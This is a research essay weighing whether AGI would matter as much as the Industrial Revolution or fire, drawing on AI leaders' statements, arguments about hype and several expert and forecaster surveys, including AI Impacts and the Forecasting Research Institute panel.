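In November 2025, in Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Nadella said he shared the excitement that "maybe after the Industrial Revolution this is the biggest thing". He could have meant the biggest thing since the Industrial Revolution, or the second biggest after it. He noted that economic growth took about 70 years to appear in the Industrial Revolution, and thought the process might take 20 or 25 years this time. He also said he viewed AI as a tool.

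Altman has sometimes played down AGI's impact. At Davos in January 2024, he said it would "change the world much less than we all think", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says human-level AI is coming*. That December, he said AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and "matter much less", according to Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence*. But in New Delhi in February 2026, he said AGI felt "pretty close at this point" and the world was not prepared, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026).

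Altman has also used the Industrial Revolution to reassure people. In an interview with *The Indian Express*, he said that those who panicked about jobs at the time "were shockingly wrong", according to NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*. Fortune reported that Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, draws the same lesson from agriculture, electricity and the internet. Used this way, the comparison means that society adapted before and will adapt again. A listener who hears only "like the Industrial Revolution" can't tell whether the speaker is warning of an upheaval or promising that people will get through it.

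Yann LeCun is probably the best-known critic of AGI talk among AI researchers. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before founding AMI Labs. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called the obsession with AGI overhyped, as Panda (2026) reported in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. According to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit*, he argued that machines were still far from human intelligence and that AI was better understood as a tool to amplify people's abilities. According to Angelo (2026), in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*, he objected in May to executives' predictions of mass unemployment, which he said were making high school students depressed.

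Yet in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun likens language models to the printing press, which he credits with mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. He was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI, so he mainly meant that both technologies spread knowledge. Still, the comparison is a large one, since Silver ranks the printing press alongside fire. LeCun disagrees with Hassabis about how soon human-level machines will arrive and what methods will produce them, but none of these remarks suggests that such machines would matter little.

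Some critics doubt that AGI will arrive at all. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks computers will take "a long time, if ever" to match human intelligence (Barfield 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). The political scientist Henry Farrell argues that large models can never be intelligent in the way that people, or even bumblebees, are. Both could still accept that AGI would matter as much as fire if somebody built it. "AI as Normal Technology" raises a different objection and predicts that even very capable AI will spread slowly.

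### How strong the statements are

The table sorts the main statements by nine people who build or sell AI, or did at the time.

| Speaker | Past event | Date given | What the speaker meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2017 | Electricity | Next several years | Existing kinds of AI |
| Pichai, 2018–2023 | Fire, electricity | None | AI in general |
| Altman, 2021 | Fire, the wheel | Next 100 years | All technology |
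| Altman, 2024 | None ("much less than we all think") | Sooner than most expect | AGI |
| Huang, 2024 | Industrial Revolution | Already begun | Existing AI |
| Nadella, November 2025 | Industrial Revolution | 20–25 years | AI in general |
| Hassabis, 2025–2026 | Industrial Revolution, times ten | AGI around 2030, effects over a decade | AGI |
| Achiam, 2026 | Agricultural, industrial and internet revolutions | None | AI in general |
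| Amodei, 2026 | None ("faster" than earlier technologies) | Soon | AI near human level |
| LeCun, 2026 | Printing press | None | Language models |

Eight of the ten entries name a past event as a comparison. Only Hassabis refers to AGI, claims an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's, and gives a date. Of the other seven, Ng, Huang and LeCun were talking about the kind of AI that already existed, and Altman was talking about a century of progress in every field. Pichai and Achiam gave no date, and Nadella hedged with "maybe". Even Hassabis gave no probability that the effects would be so large, though he told the podcast covered by The Decoder that there was a "very good chance" of AGI arriving within five years.

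The opinions of nine famous people don't show what most technologists think. Journalists chose whom to interview and what to print, and an executive who expects AI to matter about as much as spreadsheets is unlikely to make the news. Repetition also makes the view look more common than it is. Pichai's comparison has produced headlines since 2018 and Hassabis's has appeared in several outlets, but each is one person's opinion. On forecasting panels, the median expert expects slower change than these company leaders do.

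### The argument that it is a sales pitch

AI companies need enormous sums of money, and predictions of a revolution help them raise it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that AGI is central to their pitch to investors. Current systems improve with more data and computing power, so a belief that AGI is near justifies buying more of both, which favours the few companies that already control them. The prospect of AGI also gives governments a reason to support those companies, and makes drawbacks such as energy use look small beside the expected benefits.

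By this argument, even warnings can help sales, because they make the product sound powerful. Kersting told Barfield that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off", and that their talk of danger suggests only they can be trusted to run the technology. LeCun said more bluntly in Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) that chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Hassabis partly agrees, and said at Stanford that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that there might be "ulterior motives behind some of that messaging", such as raising money.

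A common reply is that some leaders talked this way long before they had anything to sell. When OpenAI launched as a non-profit in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, it announced that "it's hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society". Hassabis recalls pitching DeepMind to investors in 2010 with a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because Hassabis was asking investors for money even though he had no product. But he also recalls that his pitch confused them, and people rarely keep using a confusing pitch unless they believe it. His statement to Axios (2024) that it had been obvious to him for decades that AI was "the biggest thing" is weaker evidence, because he made it after he had succeeded. Altman's claim in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that he believed in AGI's importance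 before OpenAI existed is weaker evidence for the same reason.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, has another explanation for why company leaders sound confident. He told Barfield that people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for the companies developing them. If so, the leaders' belief came before their financial interest, and they are more sincere than the sales-pitch argument suggests. They would still be no more representative of technologists in general, because doubters would tend to work elsewhere.

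Some people with less to gain say similar things. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 because of his fears about the technology. On the day he won a Nobel Prize in 2024, he said its influence would be "comparable with the Industrial Revolution". Ó hÉigeartaigh said that AGI "would be the biggest thing that would ever happen", though his career also depends on the subject being important. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, testified to the US Congress in 2024 that outsiders often treat AGI as a fantasy or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at large technology companies pursue it as "an entirely serious goal" (quoted in *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini, 2025). Her testimony is useful because it describes what people inside the companies believe, rather than what their chief executives tell the public.

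Political and religious leaders also make the comparison. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in 2023 that AI would bring a change as far-reaching as the Industrial Revolution, and in 2025 Pope Leo XIV told his cardinals that the Church faced "another industrial revolution". These leaders don't sell AI, but they didn't form their views independently of the people who do, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the developers' own statements. Fisher and Severini point out that when António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for action on AI in 2023, he cited the developers' alarm.

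People on every side also face accusations of self-interest. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused chief executives who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would protect them from competitors. LeCun's company is betting on methods other than language models, so he too benefits if people doubt that language models will lead to AGI. When Altman played AGI down in 2024, analysts cited by Beebom suspected that he wanted to end OpenAI's exclusive partnership with Microsoft. A commercial motive could explain why Altman would say either that AGI will change everything or that it will matter much less, so we can't infer from his motives which one he believes.

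How much we learn from a statement depends on how likely the speaker would be to make it without believing it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an executive believes AGI will rival the Industrial Revolution. If 90% of executives who believe this would say so in public, and 60% of those who don't would also say so, hearing the claim should raise the reader's estimate to only 60%. If making the claim could hurt the speaker, so that 50% of believers and only 5% of non-believers would make it, the estimate should rise to about 91%. Most statements by chief executives are closer to the first case, though Hassabis's pitch in 2010 may have been closer to the second.

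### Promises, beliefs and earlier comparisons with fire

The central idea in the sociology of expectations is that promises about a technology help bring about the future they describe, by attracting money and recruits and by setting goals for researchers. Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, described how a promise becomes a requirement once enough people accept it. A company whose rivals all promise AGI may lose investors and staff if it promises less. Fisher and Severini find a similar pressure in AI, where the belief that AGI will transform society gives each competitor a reason to build it first. Similar claims from several leaders are therefore not independent evidence.

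The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile accuracy gives another reason for caution. He found that the people who built the guidance systems were fairly uncertain about them because they knew the systems' weaknesses. The most confident people were managers and users who were committed to the technology but didn't build it. If AI follows the same pattern, chief executives will sound surer than many of their engineers.

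Technical knowledge may not settle the disagreement. Fisher and Severini argue that the disagreement depends largely on people's views of history, such as whether they expect technological progress to keep accelerating. Their earliest example is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had no financial motive, which makes it easier to believe that he was sincere but did not make his prediction more accurate.

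People have also compared earlier technologies to fire. In a 1947 letter asking for donations to a committee of atomic scientists, Albert Einstein called atomic energy "the most revolutionary force since prehistoric man's discovery of fire". In the first issue of the technology magazine *Wired*, in 1993, co-founder Louis Rossetto wrote that the digital revolution was bringing "social changes so profound their only parallel is probably the discovery of fire". The political scientist Dave Karpf called Altman's 2021 essay "a mess" in *Let's tap the brakes on this A.I. hype-train*. He thinks the essay echoes the rhetoric of the early internet.

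By Silver's ranking, Einstein was roughly right about nuclear weapons, though nuclear power supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity. Rossetto's claim was one level too high. Both seem to have been sincere, and both wanted money from readers, Einstein for his committee and Rossetto for his magazine. Nobody could have told from their words or motives which of them would prove closer to the truth.

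## Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, put the same questions about what they expect from AI to thousands of people who publish AI research. Even the latest published results are dated, since respondents answered in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The group ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026.

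### Who answered

All three surveys went to people who had recently published at leading AI venues, mostly conferences.

| Survey | Researchers contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |

The first two surveys drew on researchers from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added four more venues, which seems to have made little difference to the forecasts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found that forecasts for human-level AI differed by about three months between researchers from the old and new venues.

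The response rate was 15%, so the people who answered could easily differ from those who didn't. In particular, researchers who already expect dramatic things from AI may be keener to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the survey to them only as about "the future of AI progress". It also offered them $50 for about 16 minutes' work, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, which suggests that enthusiasts didn't make up much of the sample.

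Grace and colleagues also compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. The survey therefore under-represents company staff, including those at the AI companies whose leaders make the largest claims. It also leans towards people early in their careers, and the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

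These checks are better than those in most surveys of AI researchers, but AI Impacts aimed them mainly at its questions about dates and human extinction. They are less useful for detecting any bias in the answers on technological progress, which are the most relevant to the claim about the Industrial Revolution.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is stricter than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people.

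The surveys had no question on whether HLMI would matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, but they had three on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself. Each participant received one of the three.

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked one group of researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point. It asked them how likely it was that the rate of global technological improvement would then "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" as a result. The median answers were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years, so at least half of the group put the thirty-year chance at 80% or higher.

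Another group made the same assumption and estimated the chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions. Their median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

The remaining group read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Participants then rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". The table combines the 2023 answers with those in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which also gives the figures for 2016.

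| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| *Number of answers* | *232* | *386* | *299* |

The median answer was "about even" every time, but many respondents thought the argument was probably right and many others thought it was probably wrong. In 2023, the share choosing each of the five options was not far from the 20% expected if people had picked at random.

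A distribution this flat can also be summarised in very different ways. In 2023, 53% of respondents gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being right, which is the result Grace and colleagues emphasise. But 71% gave it no better than a roughly even chance. With only 299 answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so we can't be sure that the 53% reflects a majority of researchers.

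The answers from the different groups are fairly consistent. Suppose the chance of a tenfold speed-up is the same every year after HLMI arrives. A cumulative chance of 20% after two years would then grow to 43% after five years, close to the "about even" answer for the five-year argument. It would reach 96% after thirty years, but the median researcher said 80%. Many researchers apparently think that if the speed-up doesn't come soon after HLMI, it may take decades or never come.

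Researchers' views about what would follow HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2023. An earlier version of Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) lists the medians for all three surveys. The only one that moved was the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans within thirty years of HLMI, which rose from 50% to 60%. Over the same period, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047, with nearly all of the change coming between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT's release seems to have changed when researchers expect HLMI but not what they expect it to do. Their 2023 answers about its effects may therefore be closer to their current views than their 2023 dates are, though we can't confirm that until AI Impacts publishes newer answers.

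### How close this is to the claim

Among the large surveys of AI researchers, these questions come closest to asking whether AGI would be as big as the Industrial Revolution. They ask people to assume the technology exists, so a researcher who thinks it is a century away can still give a meaningful answer. They also ask how large its effects would be and suggest a number.

A tenfold increase is more than the claim requires. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that British productivity growth rose only about 2.5-fold during industrialisation. If productivity in a rich country grows by 1% a year, a tenfold increase would raise growth to 10%, enough for roughly one Industrial Revolution per decade. A researcher who expects progress to become four times faster could believe that AGI will rival the Industrial Revolution and still tell AI Impacts that a tenfold increase is unlikely.

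In other ways, the questions ask for less than the claim does:

- They are about the pace of technology, which is different from how people live. A flood of new inventions could spread slowly, as steam did.
- The factor of ten is only an example of a "dramatic" increase, so some respondents may have had a smaller one in mind.
- The five-year argument says only that the feedback loop "could" make progress ten times faster, and a person can accept that without expecting it to happen.
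- HLMI is more capable than many versions of AGI. Someone might expect enormous effects from machines that do every job more cheaply than people, but much smaller ones from an expensive system that can do only office work.

So we can't translate the median of 80% into a share of researchers who agree with the claim. But at least half of the researchers who answered this question thought that human-level AI would very probably transform the pace of technology within a generation. That makes it hard to argue that the claim is a fringe view when it is conditional on human-level AI being built.

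In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues ran a smaller survey with wording closer to the claim in question. They asked researchers who publish at computational linguistics conferences, where much of the work on language models appears, whether automation due to AI could plausibly lead to changes this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Of those surveyed, 73% agreed, but because the question said "plausibly", a person could agree while putting the chance at 20%. The sample was also weak, since about 5% of the target population took part (327 of 6,323), according to Grace and colleagues.

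AI Impacts also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of HLMI would be for humanity. Participants divided 100% probability among five outcomes. In 2023, they gave an average of 23% to "extremely good" outcomes, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and 9% to "extremely bad" ones, such as human extinction. Together, these amount to about a one-in-three chance of an extreme outcome. We can't tell from the other two-thirds how many participants expect small effects, because even "more or less neutral" could describe huge benefits canceled out by huge harms.

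The questions about extinction better measure how many researchers give the claim at least some probability. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 655 people for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within the next 100 years. Unlike the questions about technological progress, this one has a time limit and doesn't require people to assume that HLMI will exist. About 41% said at least 10%. Extinction or such a loss of power would be a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution. If a one-in-ten chance is enough to count as holding the view, about four in ten of these researchers hold a version of it, even without counting others who expect equally large benefits.

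People's estimates of small probabilities can be very unstable. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. Those who were first shown the odds of other unlikely events gave estimates lower than the others' by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but a busy researcher's answer of 10% may not reflect a settled belief.

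### How wording changes the dates

Forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys varied greatly with the wording of the question. Some participants estimated when HLMI would be possible, while others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that for any occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts were decades apart, even though the two sound almost the same and a machine that can do every task in a job can presumably do the job.

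| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (all occupations) | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 77 | 104 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why answers to the HLMI and labour questions differed. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People also reached the labour question only after estimating when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem harder. From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suggest that some people may have been thinking about when employers would use the machines, although they were instructed to consider only whether automation was possible.

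Respondents also expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers some years after machines could outperform people at every task, even though AI research is made up of tasks. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on AI doing nearly all research, so a researcher thinking about tasks could expect the explosion much sooner than one thinking about jobs.

The forecasts also depended on how the survey asked the question. Half of the participants estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put the 50% point in 2040, 17 years after the survey, while the second group's put it in 2057, 34 years after. Nobody knows which version of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts combines them with equal weight.

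AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047. This date can differ a lot from the median researcher's forecast. Suppose three researchers are each certain of their date, and two say 2100 while one says 2030. The median is 2100, but the average curve is already at 33% in 2030. Many writers still treat 2047 as the median researcher's forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, calls it a "median estimate".

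These problems affect any version of the claim that includes a date. Combining a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 with an 80% chance of a tenfold speed-up within thirty years of it gives a rough forecast of at least a 40% chance that technological progress will have sped up tenfold by 2077. If we start from the date for full automation of labour instead, we get the same probability by 2146. The calculation mixes answers from different people, so neither year is very reliable. But a seemingly minor change in wording moves the result by 69 years without changing the conditional claim.

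AI researchers would probably now give a date earlier than 2047. Their 2023 forecast was already 13 years earlier than their 2022 forecast. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for general AI then moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. Metaculus users are not a sample of AI researchers, but they have seen the same news.

Well before ChatGPT, many experts expected human-level AI within a few decades. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050. The experts also gave about a one-in-three chance that it would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

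Few researchers see their own forecasts as outliers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", while 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% said "not much". But the dates they gave varied widely, so some of them must have misjudged what their colleagues think, and they can also misjudge which opinions are extreme.

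### Doubts about current methods

The press often cites a newer survey as evidence that researchers doubt AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) published it in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that adding computing power and data to current AI models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that about two-thirds of the sample worked in universities and 19% in companies.

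News reports described the result inaccurately. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* implied that the question was about language models, but it covered current approaches to AI in general. TechSpot described "growing skepticism", but a single survey can't show growth without an earlier result to compare it with.

More importantly, the question was about how to build AGI. A researcher who thinks AGI will need a new idea may still believe it would change the world. Yann LeCun, whose company is pursuing methods other than language models, is an example. Similarly, an engineer in 1890 could have been right that steam engines were too heavy for aeroplanes and still have thought flying would matter a great deal.

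The 24 researchers on the AAAI panel found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and lacked the kind of memory that people have for specific events, according to The Decoder. In early 2025, the panel saw these weaknesses as obstacles to building AGI, but they give no reason to think that a system without them would have only modest effects.

Someone who doubts that current methods can produce AGI should give a lower probability to an upheaval by 2040, because it is harder to predict when AGI will arrive if it needs a breakthrough that nobody has made. The AAAI result is therefore some evidence against company leaders' confident short-term forecasts, or at least evidence that many academics didn't share them at the time. It is not evidence against the claim that AGI would matter as much as fire or the Industrial Revolution if it were built. The three-quarters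 of the sample who doubted current methods could consistently accept that claim.

The same survey found that 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. Some of the 77% may regard AGI as a distraction from useful work, and others may want caution because they think AGI would be very powerful.

Other recent surveys of researchers do little to update the findings of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues published one in 2025 with about 4,250 respondents, roughly 50% more than the AI Impacts survey had. But AI Impacts, comparing the survey with its own, reported that the response rate was only 4% and that O'Donovan and colleagues had apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still used the 2023 survey for AI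 researchers' timelines, and it used the Forecasting Research Institute's much smaller panel of experts for expectations about AI's effect on society.

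## Forecasting panels that asked for the comparison directly

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) sends the same people a new survey about once a month. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of electricity, the Industrial Revolution and other landmarks. The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers about faster technological progress, but never about the Industrial Revolution by name. LEAP's results are the most direct evidence on how many experts expect an effect that large, although the question is about AI in general, with or without AGI.

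### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues recruited experts from four fields. For computer science, they listed the most-cited AI researchers and researchers with top-rated papers at leading conferences. Their economists had published influential work on AI and technology, attended conferences on the subject, or belonged to an established panel of prominent American economists. They found industry experts among the contributors to the largest AI models and the staff of the best-funded AI companies, and they picked policy researchers at random from 62 think tanks and research programmes. They also asked invitees to suggest two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

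| Field | People on the lists | Took part | Share | Final panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| *Total* | *4,013* | *280* | *7.0%* | *339* |

*The last column covers everyone who completed at least one of the first three surveys, sorted by current job.*

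The response rate was 7%, less than half that of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and it was lowest among people in industry. Only 20 of the 339 experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered.

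Murphy and colleagues corrected for both gaps by weighting some people's answers more heavily than others'. Each laboratory employee counted about twice, and the results barely changed. But weighting can only correct for traits the researchers measured. If the economists who joined were more excited about AI than equally experienced economists who declined, the weights would not remove that bias.

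The institute also surveys two comparison groups. One has 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most of them were in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence agency. The other group has about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of these had taken part in the institute's earlier studies, so they are probably more used to thinking in probabilities than a typical voter.

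Experts receive about $167 for each survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute also pays prizes for accuracy, under scoring rules that reward people for reporting what they actually believe. It can't pay accuracy prizes for the question about 2040, because it will never decide which answer was right. It offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations instead, so panelists had no financial reason to answer that question accurately.

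### What the panel answered

Panelists divided 100% among levels 5 to 10 of the Technological Richter Scale, according to how likely they thought AI was to reach each level of "net impact on human society" by the end of 2040. The institute's examples of level 9 include the Industrial Revolution but not fire, so the answers are better evidence about the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. The word "net" could also have confused panelists. Someone who expected enormous benefits and equally enormous harms might have favored a high level because so much would change, or a low one because the two would cancel out.

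| Average probability | Level 7 or below | Level 8 | Level 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 2025 | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Experts, 2025 | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Experts, 2026 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 34.5% | 34% | 31.5% |

In 2026 the experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, for a total of 35% for the top two levels. The superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. Between the two surveys, experts moved seven percentage points out of the lower levels, four to level 8 and three to levels 9 and 10, so more of the gain went to the comparison with electricity than to the comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

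Some of this change could come from differences in who answered, so the Forecasting Research Institute also compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys. It calculated each person's expected level by multiplying each level by the probability that person gave it and adding the results. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

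The averages changed little, but some individuals' answers changed much more. Over nine months, about 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one, and 11% lowered it by more than one. Each level nominally represents a factor of ten, so about a quarter of participants changed their estimate of AI's effect more than tenfold. Many of them probably don't have a settled opinion.

An average level of about 8 doesn't mean that the experts expect AI to match electricity. Someone who gives 50% to level 6 and 50% to level 10 also has an expected level of 8, and thinks AI will either resemble the VCR or rival the rise of humans. The average level also gives little weight to extreme outcomes. If electricity's effect is 1, then level 9 is 10 and level 10 is 100, taking the scale literally. The experts' 2026 answers then imply an average effect of

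0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100 = 13.75

The lower levels add almost nothing. An effect of 13.75 corresponds to about level 9.1, slightly above the Industrial Revolution, while averaging the levels from the same answers places AI near electricity. The exact number means little because nobody can verify the factors of ten between levels, but it depends heavily on a minority of the probability, with four-fifths of the total coming from the 11% chance of level 10.

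Some of the probability on level 10 may reflect fear of disaster. In its next survey, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Both figures are well below 11%, even though they cover ten more years. Most of the probability on level 10 therefore seems to reflect other kinds of change, although a few very worried experts could raise an average without affecting a median.

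The institute plans to ask its recurring questions roughly once a year, so the panel's next answers about 2040 should come in 2027.

### What an average of 35% can mean

You can't work out from an average probability how many people believe something. If each of 100 experts gives a 35% chance that AI will rival the Industrial Revolution by 2040, none of them thinks it probably will. The average is also 35% if 35 of them are certain that it will and 65 are certain that it won't. As many as 70 could give at least a 50% chance without changing the average, if those 70 say exactly 50% and the other 30 say zero.

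We can infer more from the average about people who think the outcome is merely possible. At least 28 of the 100 must give it a chance of 10% or more. If only 27 did, the average would be below 35% even if all 27 were certain and everyone else said just under 10%. So if a 10% chance is enough to count as holding the view, more than a quarter of the weighted panel holds it. The true share is probably much higher, because only an extremely divided panel would produce the minimum.

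The institute also reported each person's modal forecast, the level they considered most likely. Among experts who answered both surveys, the share choosing level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 (38%) in 2025 to level 8 (43%) in 2026. The institute's announcement does not include the share for levels 9 and 10. Among the experts, it is at most 47%, and lower if any of them still chose level 7 or below.

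Even that share would not show how many experts expect AI to rival the Industrial Revolution. If an expert gave 34% to level 8 and 33% each to levels 9 and 10, level 8 would be the level they think most likely, but they would still see a 66% chance of level 9 or higher. Some of the 53% may have answered this way.

The spread of individual answers would best show whether the panel has a distinct group of believers, but Murphy and colleagues report only averages for this question. They do give the spread for others. On the chance that AI will help solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of experts said 30% or less and a quarter said 81% or more. Answers about rapid AI progress by 2030 were closer together, with the middle half between 10% and 30%.

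If the answers about 2040 are spread out like those on mathematics, many experts probably think AI will rival the Industrial Revolution by then. If they are as close together as those on rapid progress, few experts think so, but most consider it a serious possibility. Across all the questions where experts gave a range, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation, and experts' own uncertainty for the other 49%. It is therefore unlikely that everyone on the panel says 35%, or that everyone is certain.

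### How the 2040 deadline affects the answers

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and a 25% chance that, if it does arrive, it will exist by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Yet the average expert gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by the end of 2040.

Even if any AGI built by 2039 immediately changed society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that would explain only 20 of the 35 percentage points. The other 15 would have to come from AI that falls short of AGI, or from AGI that arrives during 2040. The 15 points are approximate because this comparison mixes medians with averages, but many experts seem to think that AI could rival the Industrial Revolution without being able to do every office job. Some may also have answered the two questions without checking that their answers were consistent.

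The 2040 deadline also makes the answers understate support for the conditional claim. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 and expects it to be a level 10 event might reasonably choose level 8 for 2040. This view is probably common, since the conditional median date for AGI was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

A panelist asked a similar question about steam in 1769, the year of Watt's patent, would have been right to give it a low rank for 1784, but that rank would not have shown how important steam would eventually become.

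### Why the experts disagree

Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and Murphy and colleagues summarised the main arguments on each side. Experts who chose high levels tended to think that intelligence differs from other inventions because it can improve itself. One expected progress to become self-reinforcing well before 2040 because "AI will modify AI". Others argued that AI could replace human labour in most fields, which might force societies to adopt a new economic system, much as industrialisation helped bring about capitalism.

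Many of those who chose low levels focused less on what AI could do than on how quickly everything else could change. One expert compared the economy to world shipping, where a blockage in the Suez or Panama Canal becomes much more expensive if trade grows quickly. The economy may have thousands of similar bottlenecks that nobody will notice until AI speeds up the work around them. Experts on this side often mentioned energy, chips and manufacturing capacity.

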